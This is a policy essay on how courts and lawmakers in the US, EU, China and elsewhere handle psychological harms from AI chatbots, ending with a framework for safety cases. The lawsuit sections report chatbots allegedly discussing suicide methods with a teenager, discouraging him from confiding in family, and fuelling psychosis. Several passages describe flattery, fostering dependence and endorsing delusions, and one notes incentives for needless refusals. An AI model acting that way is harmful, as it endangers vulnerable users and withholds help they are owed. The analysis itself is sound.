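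The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows, according to a court notice it published, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would then get the chatbot without the old company's liability for injuries. Forty states objected to the rules for the sale, and the judge planned to overrule their objections, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026).

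The company named the winning bidders on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, its models and the adult users' accounts. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a license to the technology and some other assets. The court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

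The bids barely exceed the reported debts, and any secured lenders would be paid first, so there may be little left for injured users who have not yet sued. Someone whose illness becomes apparent only in 2028 may find that the old company has no money left and that the new owner is not liable. But the company had warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if nobody made a suitable bid. Users would then have lost their companions overnight, as Soulmate's users did.

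### The cases against OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide that April. They say that it discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. OpenAI denies responsibility. It has said that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used the chatbot, and that he broke the company's terms of use.

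Both sides rely partly on the same conversations. A hundred suggestions to seek help are good evidence that the safeguards sometimes worked, but they also indicate that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and continued the conversation. The user's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but don't rule it out, since a product can turn an existing risk into a death. The defense that he broke the terms of use is weaker, because makers generally have to anticipate foreseeable misuse, and teenagers often ignore such terms.

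Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, announced three more San Francisco cases on October 16, 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to the group, died by suicide after about three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The group says he had no history of mental illness and police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, it rules out some competing explanations, but his lawyers would still have to show that the conversations caused his death. The plaintiffs in the other two cases, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT caused their psychosis and say they are recovering. Unlike Habib, they can testify, and their doctors can compare their condition before, during and after they used the chatbot.

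The group expects its cases to join a coordinated proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Families in a coordinated proceeding don't have to fight separately over the same internal documents, though each must still prove what caused its own injury. Another plaintiff argues that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

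States have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida on June 1, 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Florida alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous, and blames it for users' suicides and for a part in mass shootings. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Moen reports that at least six more states sued OpenAI on October 14. These suits rely on consumer protection law, which usually lets a state seek penalties for deceptive or unfair conduct without proving what caused one person's illness. A state might therefore win by showing that OpenAI misled the public about safety, even if nobody could prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

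According to Moen, as of October 25, 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, and no court had ruled on any of the state suits. The verdicts against Meta concerned social media.

### The European Union's new directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes several of these questions easier for injured users. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. A chatbot already on sale would probably come under the new rules once its maker substantially changed it, because the preamble treats a major software update as a new release.

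Under the directive, software is a product, including software that people use over the internet. The directive also covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, so diagnosed depression or psychosis can count as an injury even without physical harm. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, which helps someone who confided in an assistant sold for office work.

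The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
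- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

The court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the injured person shows that they are likely but technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

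### An invented injury, step by step

Suppose a company releases a new companion chatbot in Germany in March 2027. Lena, a 26-year-old graduate student, talks to it most nights. In June she becomes convinced that it has chosen her to decode messages in radio broadcasts. In July she spends three weeks in the hospital with a diagnosis of acute psychosis, and she then sues the company.

The chatbot is software released after the cutoff date, so it is a product under the new rules. Her psychosis is medically recognized damage. If she had only become a little lonelier, as assistant users may have in the trial by Zhao's team, she would have no claim, even if the same had happened to millions of other users.

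Lena's hospital records and a transcript in which the chatbot praises her theory should be enough to make her claim plausible. She asks the court to order the company to disclose its safety tests, complaint records and comparisons between versions. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. Withholding evidence therefore hurts the company, as Orben and Matias wanted when they proposed lower evidence thresholds.

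The company hands over its documents, which show that an update in May raised the share of test replies endorsing a delusional belief from 3% to 11%, and that staff kept the new version because users liked it. This is strong evidence of a defect, since the company had a safer version and people are surely entitled to expect a chatbot not to confirm their delusions.

Causation is harder to prove. Lena could argue that psychosis is a typical result of using a chatbot that endorses delusions, but researchers haven't established how often chatbots cause or worsen it. She would do better to argue that scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and that a causal link is likely. To show that it is likely, she could point out that she had never been ill before, that her delusion appeared three weeks after the update, and that it repeats phrases the chatbot used first. German judges normally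 have to be convinced that a fact is true, so having to show only that the link is likely would help her a great deal.

The company could try to rebut the presumption with medical records showing that she had stopped sleeping and begun hearing voices before she opened the app. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, a defense that most EU countries allow. That defense would probably fail because the company's own tests had found the problem. The company could not use its terms of service to exclude its liability.

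Lena would probably win on these facts. She might lose without the company's test results, because a court could attribute the same transcript to an illness that was already beginning. The directive would therefore give companies another reason not to run such tests, unless regulators required testing or courts treated the lack of it as evidence of a defect.

### How well lawsuits work

Liability's main advantage is that it brings out evidence. A plaintiff whose case survives an early motion to dismiss can usually demand internal documents and question the company's staff under oath. Matias and Penney recommend documenting cases in which companies avoided research that might reveal harm or ignored their own findings. But settlements usually come before a trial can make the evidence public. The families who sued Character.AI may have received compensation, but other parents learned little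 about how the app affected its users.

Lawsuits are also slow. Garcia's case ended more than two and a half years after her son's death and about four years after Character.AI opened to the public, without a decision on what caused the death. Meanwhile, the chatbot stayed on sale by default. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI regulation, but it is right that no later payment can undo a death. Its *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that Congress should require companies to prevent foreseeable harms to children and publish the results of safety tests, with lawsuits as a backstop.

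Courts also hear mainly from people with severe injuries. Hardly anyone sues over a small increase in loneliness or a helpful conversation that a chatbot refused to have. To avoid lawsuits, a company may therefore make its chatbot end any conversation about despair, even if continuing would help more people. The risk-utility test lets a company present evidence of benefits, but a jury that has just heard about one teenager's death may give little weight to an average improvement among other users.

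Finally, a company can't pay out more than it has, which weakens its reason to be careful. Suppose a $5 million safety improvement would reduce the chance of $500 million in injuries from 5% to 1%. It would prevent $20 million in expected harm, so it is worth making. But a company with $50 million can't lose more than that, so the improvement would save it only $2 million in expected losses, and it might reasonably decide not to pay for it. OpenAI could afford far larger judgments, so liability should influence it more than it influences the maker of a small companion app.

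The EU directive lets governments use compensation funds for people who can't recover anything because the responsible company is insolvent. This helps victims but does little to make a company more careful. Compulsory insurance could do both, as it does to some extent for drivers. An insurer would want to see safety tests before covering a chatbot, so a company would have to produce some evidence before release. But insurers have little basis for pricing a risk that nobody has measured. They might refuse to cover companion chatbots, which would effectively ban them if insurance were compulsory.

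## Laws written for chatbots, and the limits free speech sets

Some lawmakers have written rules specifically for chatbots rather than wait for lawsuits or medical regulators. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, California's in January 2026 and China's in July 2026. All three require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human and to respond when a user talks about suicide. They differ in what a company has to show, to whom, and when. American lawmakers also face a constraint that Chinese officials don't, because chatbots affect people through words and the US Constitution limits how the government can regulate speech.

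### China: an assessment before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and four other agencies issued rules on "human-like interaction services" in April 2026. The rules took effect on July 15 and cover AI services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude services without this kind of interaction, such as customer service, factual questions and answers, work assistants, education and scientific research.

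A general-purpose assistant that a student talks to every night about her loneliness could fall on either side of that line. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test proposed by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing for deciding when a conversation is emotional. A conversation would count if two of three conditions held: the system actively recognizes emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style. An assistant that detects despair and responds with a helpline number would arguably meet the first two, while one without a detector might escape the rules. Companies could therefore have a reason to remove a safeguard. If regulators adopted this test, they would need to exempt crisis detection.

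A company covered by the rules must assess its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, or before it adds such features to an existing product. It must do so again when new technology significantly changes the service, when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when security risks may affect the public interest. The report covers:

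- safety measures and the handling of training data;
- how the company identifies users in extreme states and responds to emergencies;
- the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service;
- protections for minors and elderly people;
- complaints, and the correction of major safety problems.

App stores must check that a company has completed the assessment and filing before listing its app. This makes the duty hard to ignore, because few people will find an app that isn't in any app store.

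Most of the report is about procedures. A company has to describe its plan for suicidal users, but the report doesn't have to include a trial of whether the plan works or whether users become lonelier. Provincial officials review the reports in writing once a year. If a company skips its assessment, they can order one and inspect the company in person. The figures on users' ages and hours of use would be valuable to researchers, but companies send them only to officials.

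The rules also bar companies outright from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, catering excessively to users or inducing emotional dependence. Latham & Watkins' summary gives no measure of excessive catering, so a company can't know in advance what evidence would show it had complied. Singer and Sheehan report that a standards committee has asked for submissions on a technical standard to accompany the rules, which might eventually supply a measure.

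Fines are small. A company whose violation endangers life or health and causes harm faces a fine of at most 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. For a service with a million users, that is three cents per user. Suspension or removal from app stores would cost the company far more.

Officials don't have to show that their remedies work. The December 2025 draft would have required a human to take over any conversation in which a user clearly raised self-harm. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a seemingly private conversation could make things worse. The final rules require the company to intervene when it detects a threat to life and to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. That may save some people, but it may also teach others to hide their distress. The Chinese governance scholar Xin Yanyan, interviewed in Legal Affairs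 Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), lists the proper limits of such intervention among the questions still to be settled.

The same rules control political content. They prohibit "historical nihilism" (roughly, challenges to the Communist Party's account of history) alongside encouragement of suicide, and they require training data to comply with "socialist core values". So a company could get into trouble with the regulator over politics even if its chatbot was psychologically harmless, and a company in good standing hasn't necessarily shown that its chatbot is safe. Other governments could require the same pre-launch assessment without adopting the political rules.

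### California: from protocols to risk assessments

California's first law, SB 243, requires much less before release. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive state law specifically on companion chatbots. The law defines these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it could cover ChatGPT. But the law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and critics cited by JCOTS worry that mainstream companies will avoid the law through its exemptions.

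As passed by the California Legislature, the law requires a company to have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish the details. From July 2027, the company must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many times it referred users to crisis services. That number is hard to interpret because it could double if more users were in distress, if the detector improved, or if the company gained users. The law also requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, but must prove both the violation and the injury.

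Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed the California Legislature's stricter *AB 1064* (2025) the same day. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots "foreseeably capable" of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence, or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. The state attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday. The industry argued that the bill would take away useful tools such as AI tutors, and Newsom said it might unintentionally ban minors from using such products altogether.

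His worry was reasonable because companies could not have proved what the bill required. If a company ran 10,000 test conversations and its chatbot never encouraged self-harm, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, by the rule of three. At a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 300 failures daily. A language model can produce almost any sentence, so no company could show that its chatbot was incapable of producing a harmful one, and a single bad transcript would make the next failure foreseeable. Companies could have met a limit on how often a chatbot may fail in an agreed test.

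On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed a successor, SB 1119, as part of a package of child safety bills (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). An earlier version had passed the state senate 39 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 1, 2027, a company must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and take reasonable measures against any it finds. The company must also summarize its tests, cite the public benchmarks and research it used, and explain why if it relied only on public benchmarks (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

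Nobody outside the company has to see this assessment before the chatbot goes on sale. Independent auditors will check compliance from 2029 and must sign their findings under penalty of perjury. The attorney general gets a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public gets a shorter summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, which could exempt many of the smaller companies that specialize in companion chatbots.

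According to the successive digests published by CalMatters (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have made companies ensure that their chatbots pose no "unreasonable risk" of the listed harms to minors, and would have allowed punitive damages. The final law has neither provision. Under the original duty, a company could have followed every procedure and still broken the law if its chatbot turned out to be too dangerous. The final law mostly requires companies to look for risks and reduce the ones they find, so a company that looks less carefully has less to fix. The audits should limit this problem, at least for large companies.

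The law also requires default settings for minors that limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day, and that turn off notifications and memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these defaults. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering excessively or encouraging reliance on them for emotional support. A company that doesn't determine users' ages must give nearly all these protections to everyone.

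Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost $500 million, far more than the Chinese fines. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but only over specified duties, such as the crisis protocol, the default limits and the rules on what the chatbot says. A family can't sue over a missing or careless risk assessment, so it would have to rely on prosecutors to enforce the duty that produces the most evidence.

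SB 1119 also deletes the parts of SB 243 that apply only to minors, such as the three-hour reminders. The bill sets no date for that deletion, so it would normally take effect on January 1, 2027, while most of the replacement duties start in July. Unless lawmakers fix this, minors in California may have less protection for six months.

### Other states and bans on AI therapy

By the end of July, JCOTS had counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 had become law. Many of the proposals resemble SB 243. A presidential order in December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety. That exception encouraged some states to focus on minors, even though adults report similar harms.

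New York requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) point out in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* that both this law and California's SB 243 address only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not distress that emerges indirectly over a long conversation. A company could therefore comply fully with both laws even if its chatbot encouraged a user's delusion for a month.

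Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in 2025. In Illinois, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Even if a large trial showed that a company's chatbot relieved depression as well as a therapist does, the company could not offer it as therapy in Illinois. The Illinois ban also has the same weakness as the FDA's intended-use test, because it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that offers comfort without calling it therapy.

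A 2025 Utah law gives companies a reason to produce evidence. It offers companies with mental health chatbots a defense against claims that they practiced therapy without a license. To gain this defense, a company must file a policy with the state that describes, among other things, how it tests the chatbot to ensure that it poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would. This standard is more sensible than demanding zero risk, but few studies have counted how often therapy makes people worse, so it would be hard to tell whether a company had met it.

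### Proposals in Congress

No federal law specifically requires a company to test a chatbot for harm to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out on November 30, 2026. JCOTS listed several pending bills in August. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which had passed the House, would require disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders for minors. The GUARD Act would prohibit minors from using AI companions, regardless of any evidence that the companions are safe.

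The SAFE BOTs Act would assign the research to the Department of Health and Human Services, which would spend four years studying how chatbots affect minors' mental health. Meanwhile, companies would follow modest rules on disclosure and crisis referrals. A study of that length could detect gradual effects that a month-long trial would miss. But the bill would prevent states from passing their own laws on the same matters, so even if early results were alarming, states could not adopt stricter rules unless Congress acted.

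Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to minors and to demonstrate it with published tests. The group argues that such a duty would probably have led OpenAI to discover before release that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably refer users in crisis to a hotline or professional. That is plausible because a company can test referrals with simulated users. A test before release is much less likely to reveal whether teenagers become dependent over a year. Congress would also have to say who decides what counts as reasonable care. If only courts decided, after an injury, the duty would add published test results to ordinary negligence law but leave most of the burden of proof on the family.

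### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Online Safety Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks from illegal content and content harmful to children, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The act's main duties apply to search engines and services where users share content with each other. It covers some AI services, but Peart and colleagues note that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its definitions. Extending the act to these assistants would require companies to reduce content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm. That change would do little about dependence or delusions, though, because they can develop without any prohibited content.

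The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. A company may not sell a system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behavior if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which can include psychological harm. The system also may not exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation with similar effects. Fines can be up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

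These prohibitions are partly precautionary, because an authority can act before harm occurs if it is likely. But the authority would have to show that the chatbot used such a technique or exploited such a vulnerability, that it distorted behavior and that significant harm was at least likely. The company doesn't have to prove beforehand that its chatbot isn't manipulative. A companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye might be prohibited if they lost sleep and became ill as a result. Ordinary warmth probably wouldn't be, even if it made some people dependent.

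| Regime | Trigger | Evidence required | Reviewer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Launch, major changes, one million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Report on safety procedures, training data and usage | Provincial regulators; app stores check filings | Suspension, removal from app stores, fines up to about $30,000 |
| California SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot; annual reports from July 2027 | Published suicide protocol and number of crisis referrals | Office of Suicide Prevention receives reports | Lawsuits by injured users |
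| California SB 1119 | New or substantially modified release, from July 2027 | Documented assessment and reduction of risks to minors | Auditors from 2029; attorney general receives summaries | Up to $15,000 per affected child; some private lawsuits |
| California AB 1064 (vetoed) | Offering a companion chatbot to children | That listed harms are not foreseeable | Attorney general and courts | $25,000 per violation |
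| Illinois therapy law | Offering AI therapy | None would be enough | State licensing department | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Utah's optional defense | Company seeks the defense | Filed policy that includes safety testing | State consumer protection division receives policy | No defense without the filing |
| EU AI Act prohibitions | Selling or using a manipulative system | None from the company beforehand; authority must show likely harm | National authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
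| UK Online Safety Act | Service falls within the act's definitions | Assessment of risks from illegal and harmful content | Ofcom | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |

In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan contrasted China's central oversight with California's reliance on lawsuits. SB 1119 has since brought California closer to China's approach, because both will require an assessment before release. But neither requires a company to measure what happens to users' mental health, and neither appears to make the company wait for an official to approve the results.

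### How free speech can return the burden to government

American courts usually let a legislature regulate a product even if the evidence of harm is doubtful. But if a law restricts protected speech because of its content, the government normally has to satisfy strict scrutiny, which means proving that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A company that challenges a chatbot law therefore has to show that the law restricts protected speech. If the company succeeds, the government bears the burden of proof, even if the legislature had put it on the company.

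In the clearest example, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The state argued that its legislature could choose between competing psychological studies. The Court replied that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Most of the studies showed only correlations. Some found small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after a violent game, and the state's own expert had found similar effects from cartoons.

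Under that standard, a state that restricted speech would have to show that the speech directly causes harm. A 10% chance of harm would not be enough, even if the harm would be severe. The evidence on chatbots is better than the video game evidence in one respect, because Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues found in randomized trials that a chatbot's manner affects users' attachment and their satisfaction with other people. But those trials enrolled only adults. To defend a ban on chatbots flattering teenagers, a state would have to rely on studies of adults or on surveys that can't separate cause from effect.

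*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) was more favorable to the states. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages, and it applied a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government must still show that a law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but it needn't prove that no milder measure would work. The Court reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, and that the age check burdens adults only incidentally. The ruling should help states defend age checks for sexual chatbots, but it helps less with chatbots that talk about loneliness, a subject minors have a right to hear about.

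Lower courts disagree about how far to take this reasoning. In June 2026, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of blog posts critical of such laws, Masnick and Gellis accuse the court of accepting horror stories while ignoring evidence that complicates them. The same month, a judge in Nebraska blocked age checks and parental consent for social media but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor their children's accounts, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

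### Therapy as speech, and chatbots as speakers

*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder for a state to avoid these cases by treating a chatbot's counseling as medical treatment. Colorado had prohibited licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and a counselor who only talks with clients challenged the law. The Supreme Court held that the law restricted her speech based on viewpoint, and that lower courts should have examined it more strictly. A state therefore can't assume that calling talk treatment removes its constitutional protection.

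The Illinois ban on AI therapy could survive the decision in *Chiles*. Colorado allowed counselors to express one view of a client's identity but not the opposite view, while Illinois restricts who may provide therapy, regardless of the views they express. The plaintiff in *Chiles* was also a licensed human counselor. If courts treated the Illinois law as an ordinary licensing rule, the state would need much less evidence to defend it than if they treated it as a ban on speech.

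All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech, which is still an open question. The judge in *Garcia* declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage, and the case settled before anyone could appeal. One argument against protection is that no human chose the words. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's decisions might have less protection if AI makes them without human judgment. One argument for protection is that a company chooses its model's values and manner, much as a publisher sets a magazine's tone. As JCOTS notes, the First Amendment also protects listening, so a lonely adult user might object to a restriction even if the chatbot has no rights.

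Courts may have to answer this soon, but JCOTS wrote in August 2026 that it was too early to say whether anyone would challenge the state chatbot laws on these grounds. The closest case may be xAI's attempt to stop Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a federal judge refused to block the ban, citing the state's interest in protecting the public from sexualized images. The case is a weak guide to companion chatbots because a fake nude image can injure someone who never agreed to it, while the user of a companion chatbot usually wants the conversation that lawmakers worry about.

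### Are design duties different?

Supporters of regulation reply that a state can regulate a chatbot's design without regulating what it says. JCOTS recommends this approach. A two-hour limit applies whatever the conversation is about, and a rule against overnight notifications doesn't censor any idea. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions that ignore content, so a state could defend them with less evidence than it would need for restrictions based on content.

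SB 1119 contains both kinds of rule. Its limits on time, notifications and memory are mostly about design. Its rules against romantic interest, claims of consciousness and excessive praise depend on what the chatbot says, even though a company would follow them by changing how it trains the model. A court could strike down the speech rules and keep the design rules, because the law has a severability clause.

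But judges have also blocked design rules. In December 2025, one blocked an Arkansas law against social media features that companies know can cause harm, finding that it prohibited too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). In February 2026, another blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors on social media, as DLA Piper (2026) reports. The Virginia law set a default of one hour for users under 16, which parents could change. California's two-hour default for chatbots is similar enough to be vulnerable. The state could argue that a private chatbot conversation is less important to public debate than a social network, but that argument is weaker when a teenager asks a chatbot about politics or religion.

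The First Amendment also limits the government's power to require warnings, because it restricts compelled speech. Courts are more lenient when a business has to disclose facts that nobody seriously disputes, which should include the fact that a chatbot isn't human. A warning that chatbots damage mental health might not qualify, because studies have produced conflicting results, and a state may need stronger evidence before it can require one. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, quotes *Chiles* in its challenge to a Minnesota law that requires warnings on social media.

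Even a duty to investigate can raise free speech problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court said the state was making companies give opinions on a controversial subject and pressing them to censor what children could see. A chatbot company could make the same argument against SB 1119's risk assessments. California's best reply would be that the company is testing its own product, not judging what other people have written. That reply is strongest for measurable behavior, such as how often the chatbot gives a suicidal user a crisis number, and weaker for a judgment about whether its conversations are emotionally harmful. A legislature that wants its evidence requirements to survive a court challenge should therefore specify the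 tests as precisely as it can and require as few opinions from the company as possible.

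## What a safety case for emotional use would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in dangerous industries already use them. A company could fill California's new risk assessment with test scores without explaining why they show that its chatbot is safe enough to sell, but a safety case has to include that explanation. Because the company has to write the safety case, it bears the burden of proof, and a gap in the argument counts against release.

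### From reactors to language models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal safety case to Britain's nuclear industry, which introduced it in 1965. Safety cases suit regulation in which officials set goals and each company shows how its own design meets them. Britain later required them from railway companies and offshore oil platforms. By 2014, about three-quarters of its military aircraft had one in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that links claims to evidence.

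A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Writers often leave out the arguments. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published AI example for going straight from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

The claim, the evidence and the argument can each fail. Suppose a company claims that its assistant rarely endorses delusions, citing a test in which it did so in only 1% of 2,000 simulated conversations. Records showing that it does so in 10% of real conversations with deluded users would refute the claim. If the program that graded the simulations missed most of the endorsements, the evidence would be wrong. And if simulated users give up their delusions more easily than real people do, the argument would fail even if the 1% figure were accurate. Engineers call such doubts defeaters,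 and a good safety case lists and answers them.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed safety cases for advanced AI and noted that six British industries already used them. It focused on catastrophes, which it defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

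OpenAI has since begun to adopt safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. IT Home's *OpenAI Proposes Safety Guidelines for Frontier AI Training* (2026) reports that several senior managers would review the case for a training run, and any of them could veto it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safety Measures* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

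After release, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, OpenAI looks for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, copying of its models and misbehavior by the models themselves. Little of this concerns users' minds. Even if a widely used chatbot caused thousands of suicides a year, they would happen one at a time, and a company looking for a single disaster might never count them. Safety engineers increasingly treat some psychological harms as hazards, Feakins and colleagues note, so safety cases don't have to change much to cover them.

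Developers do have to start the safety case earlier. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers mostly write safety cases for finished models, arguing that the models are safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The decisions that make a chatbot flattering, such as training it on users' ratings, may likewise come months before anyone tests it for release.

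### The claims

A case for emotional use would need at least ten claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would count | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The case covers this version, its actual users and all foreseeable uses | Record of the model, instructions, memory and filters; sample of conversations sorted by use | A common use that the case leaves out; a product change after testing |
| The company has considered the serious hazards | Hazard list that draws on complaints, lawsuits, research, clinicians and users | A known harm missing from the list |
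| Independent people set acceptable levels of harm in advance | Dated limits, with names and reasons | Limits that the company chose alone or changed after seeing results |
| Behavior stays within the limits in long conversations | Tests over many sessions with memory switched on | Failures that become too common as conversations continue |
| Users do no worse than a comparison group, within a margin | Randomized trial with enough emotional users | A confidence interval that extends beyond the margin; uneven dropout |
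| Minors and people in crisis have effective protection | Age checks and crisis responses that work with real users | Children who pass as adults; referrals that lead nowhere |
| Nobody at the company gains from making users dependent | Training rewards, bonus targets and records of release decisions | A harmful feature that stayed because it increased use |
| The benefits justify the harms, compared with a realistic alternative | Trial against that alternative; survey of what users would do otherwise | Better results from the alternative |
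| Monitoring would detect harm in time | Check of whether it finds cases that staff already know about | Known cases that it missed |
| The company can and will withdraw the product | Thresholds that the company sets beforehand; a rehearsal; a fallback version | A threshold that the company ignored; no safer version to return to |

### An illustrative case

Wren is an invented general-purpose assistant with two million monthly users, and all figures about it are illustrative. Its maker wants to replace the current version with a warmer one that remembers past conversations.

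The company sells Wren for office work, but in a sample of conversations it finds that 12% of users, or 240,000 people a month, talk to Wren about loneliness or distress. The safety case therefore has to cover emotional use. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány et al., 2025) similarly calls for companies to monitor psychological risks after release, whether or not they intend a model for clinical use. The safety case applies only to one combination of model, instructions, memory and filters. If the company changes the underlying model a month later, it will have to show that the old evidence still applies.

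The company can start its list of hazards with reported cases. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) draws on cases involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Less dramatic harms rarely reach the news. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026) adds several, including cycles of reassurance. A man who worries about the stove might ask Wren forty times a night whether he turned it off, feel better each time, and become more dependent on asking. Losing access to a chatbot is also a hazard. In one case in *Simulating Psychological Risks*, a user became distressed and irritable when an AI companion went offline for three days.

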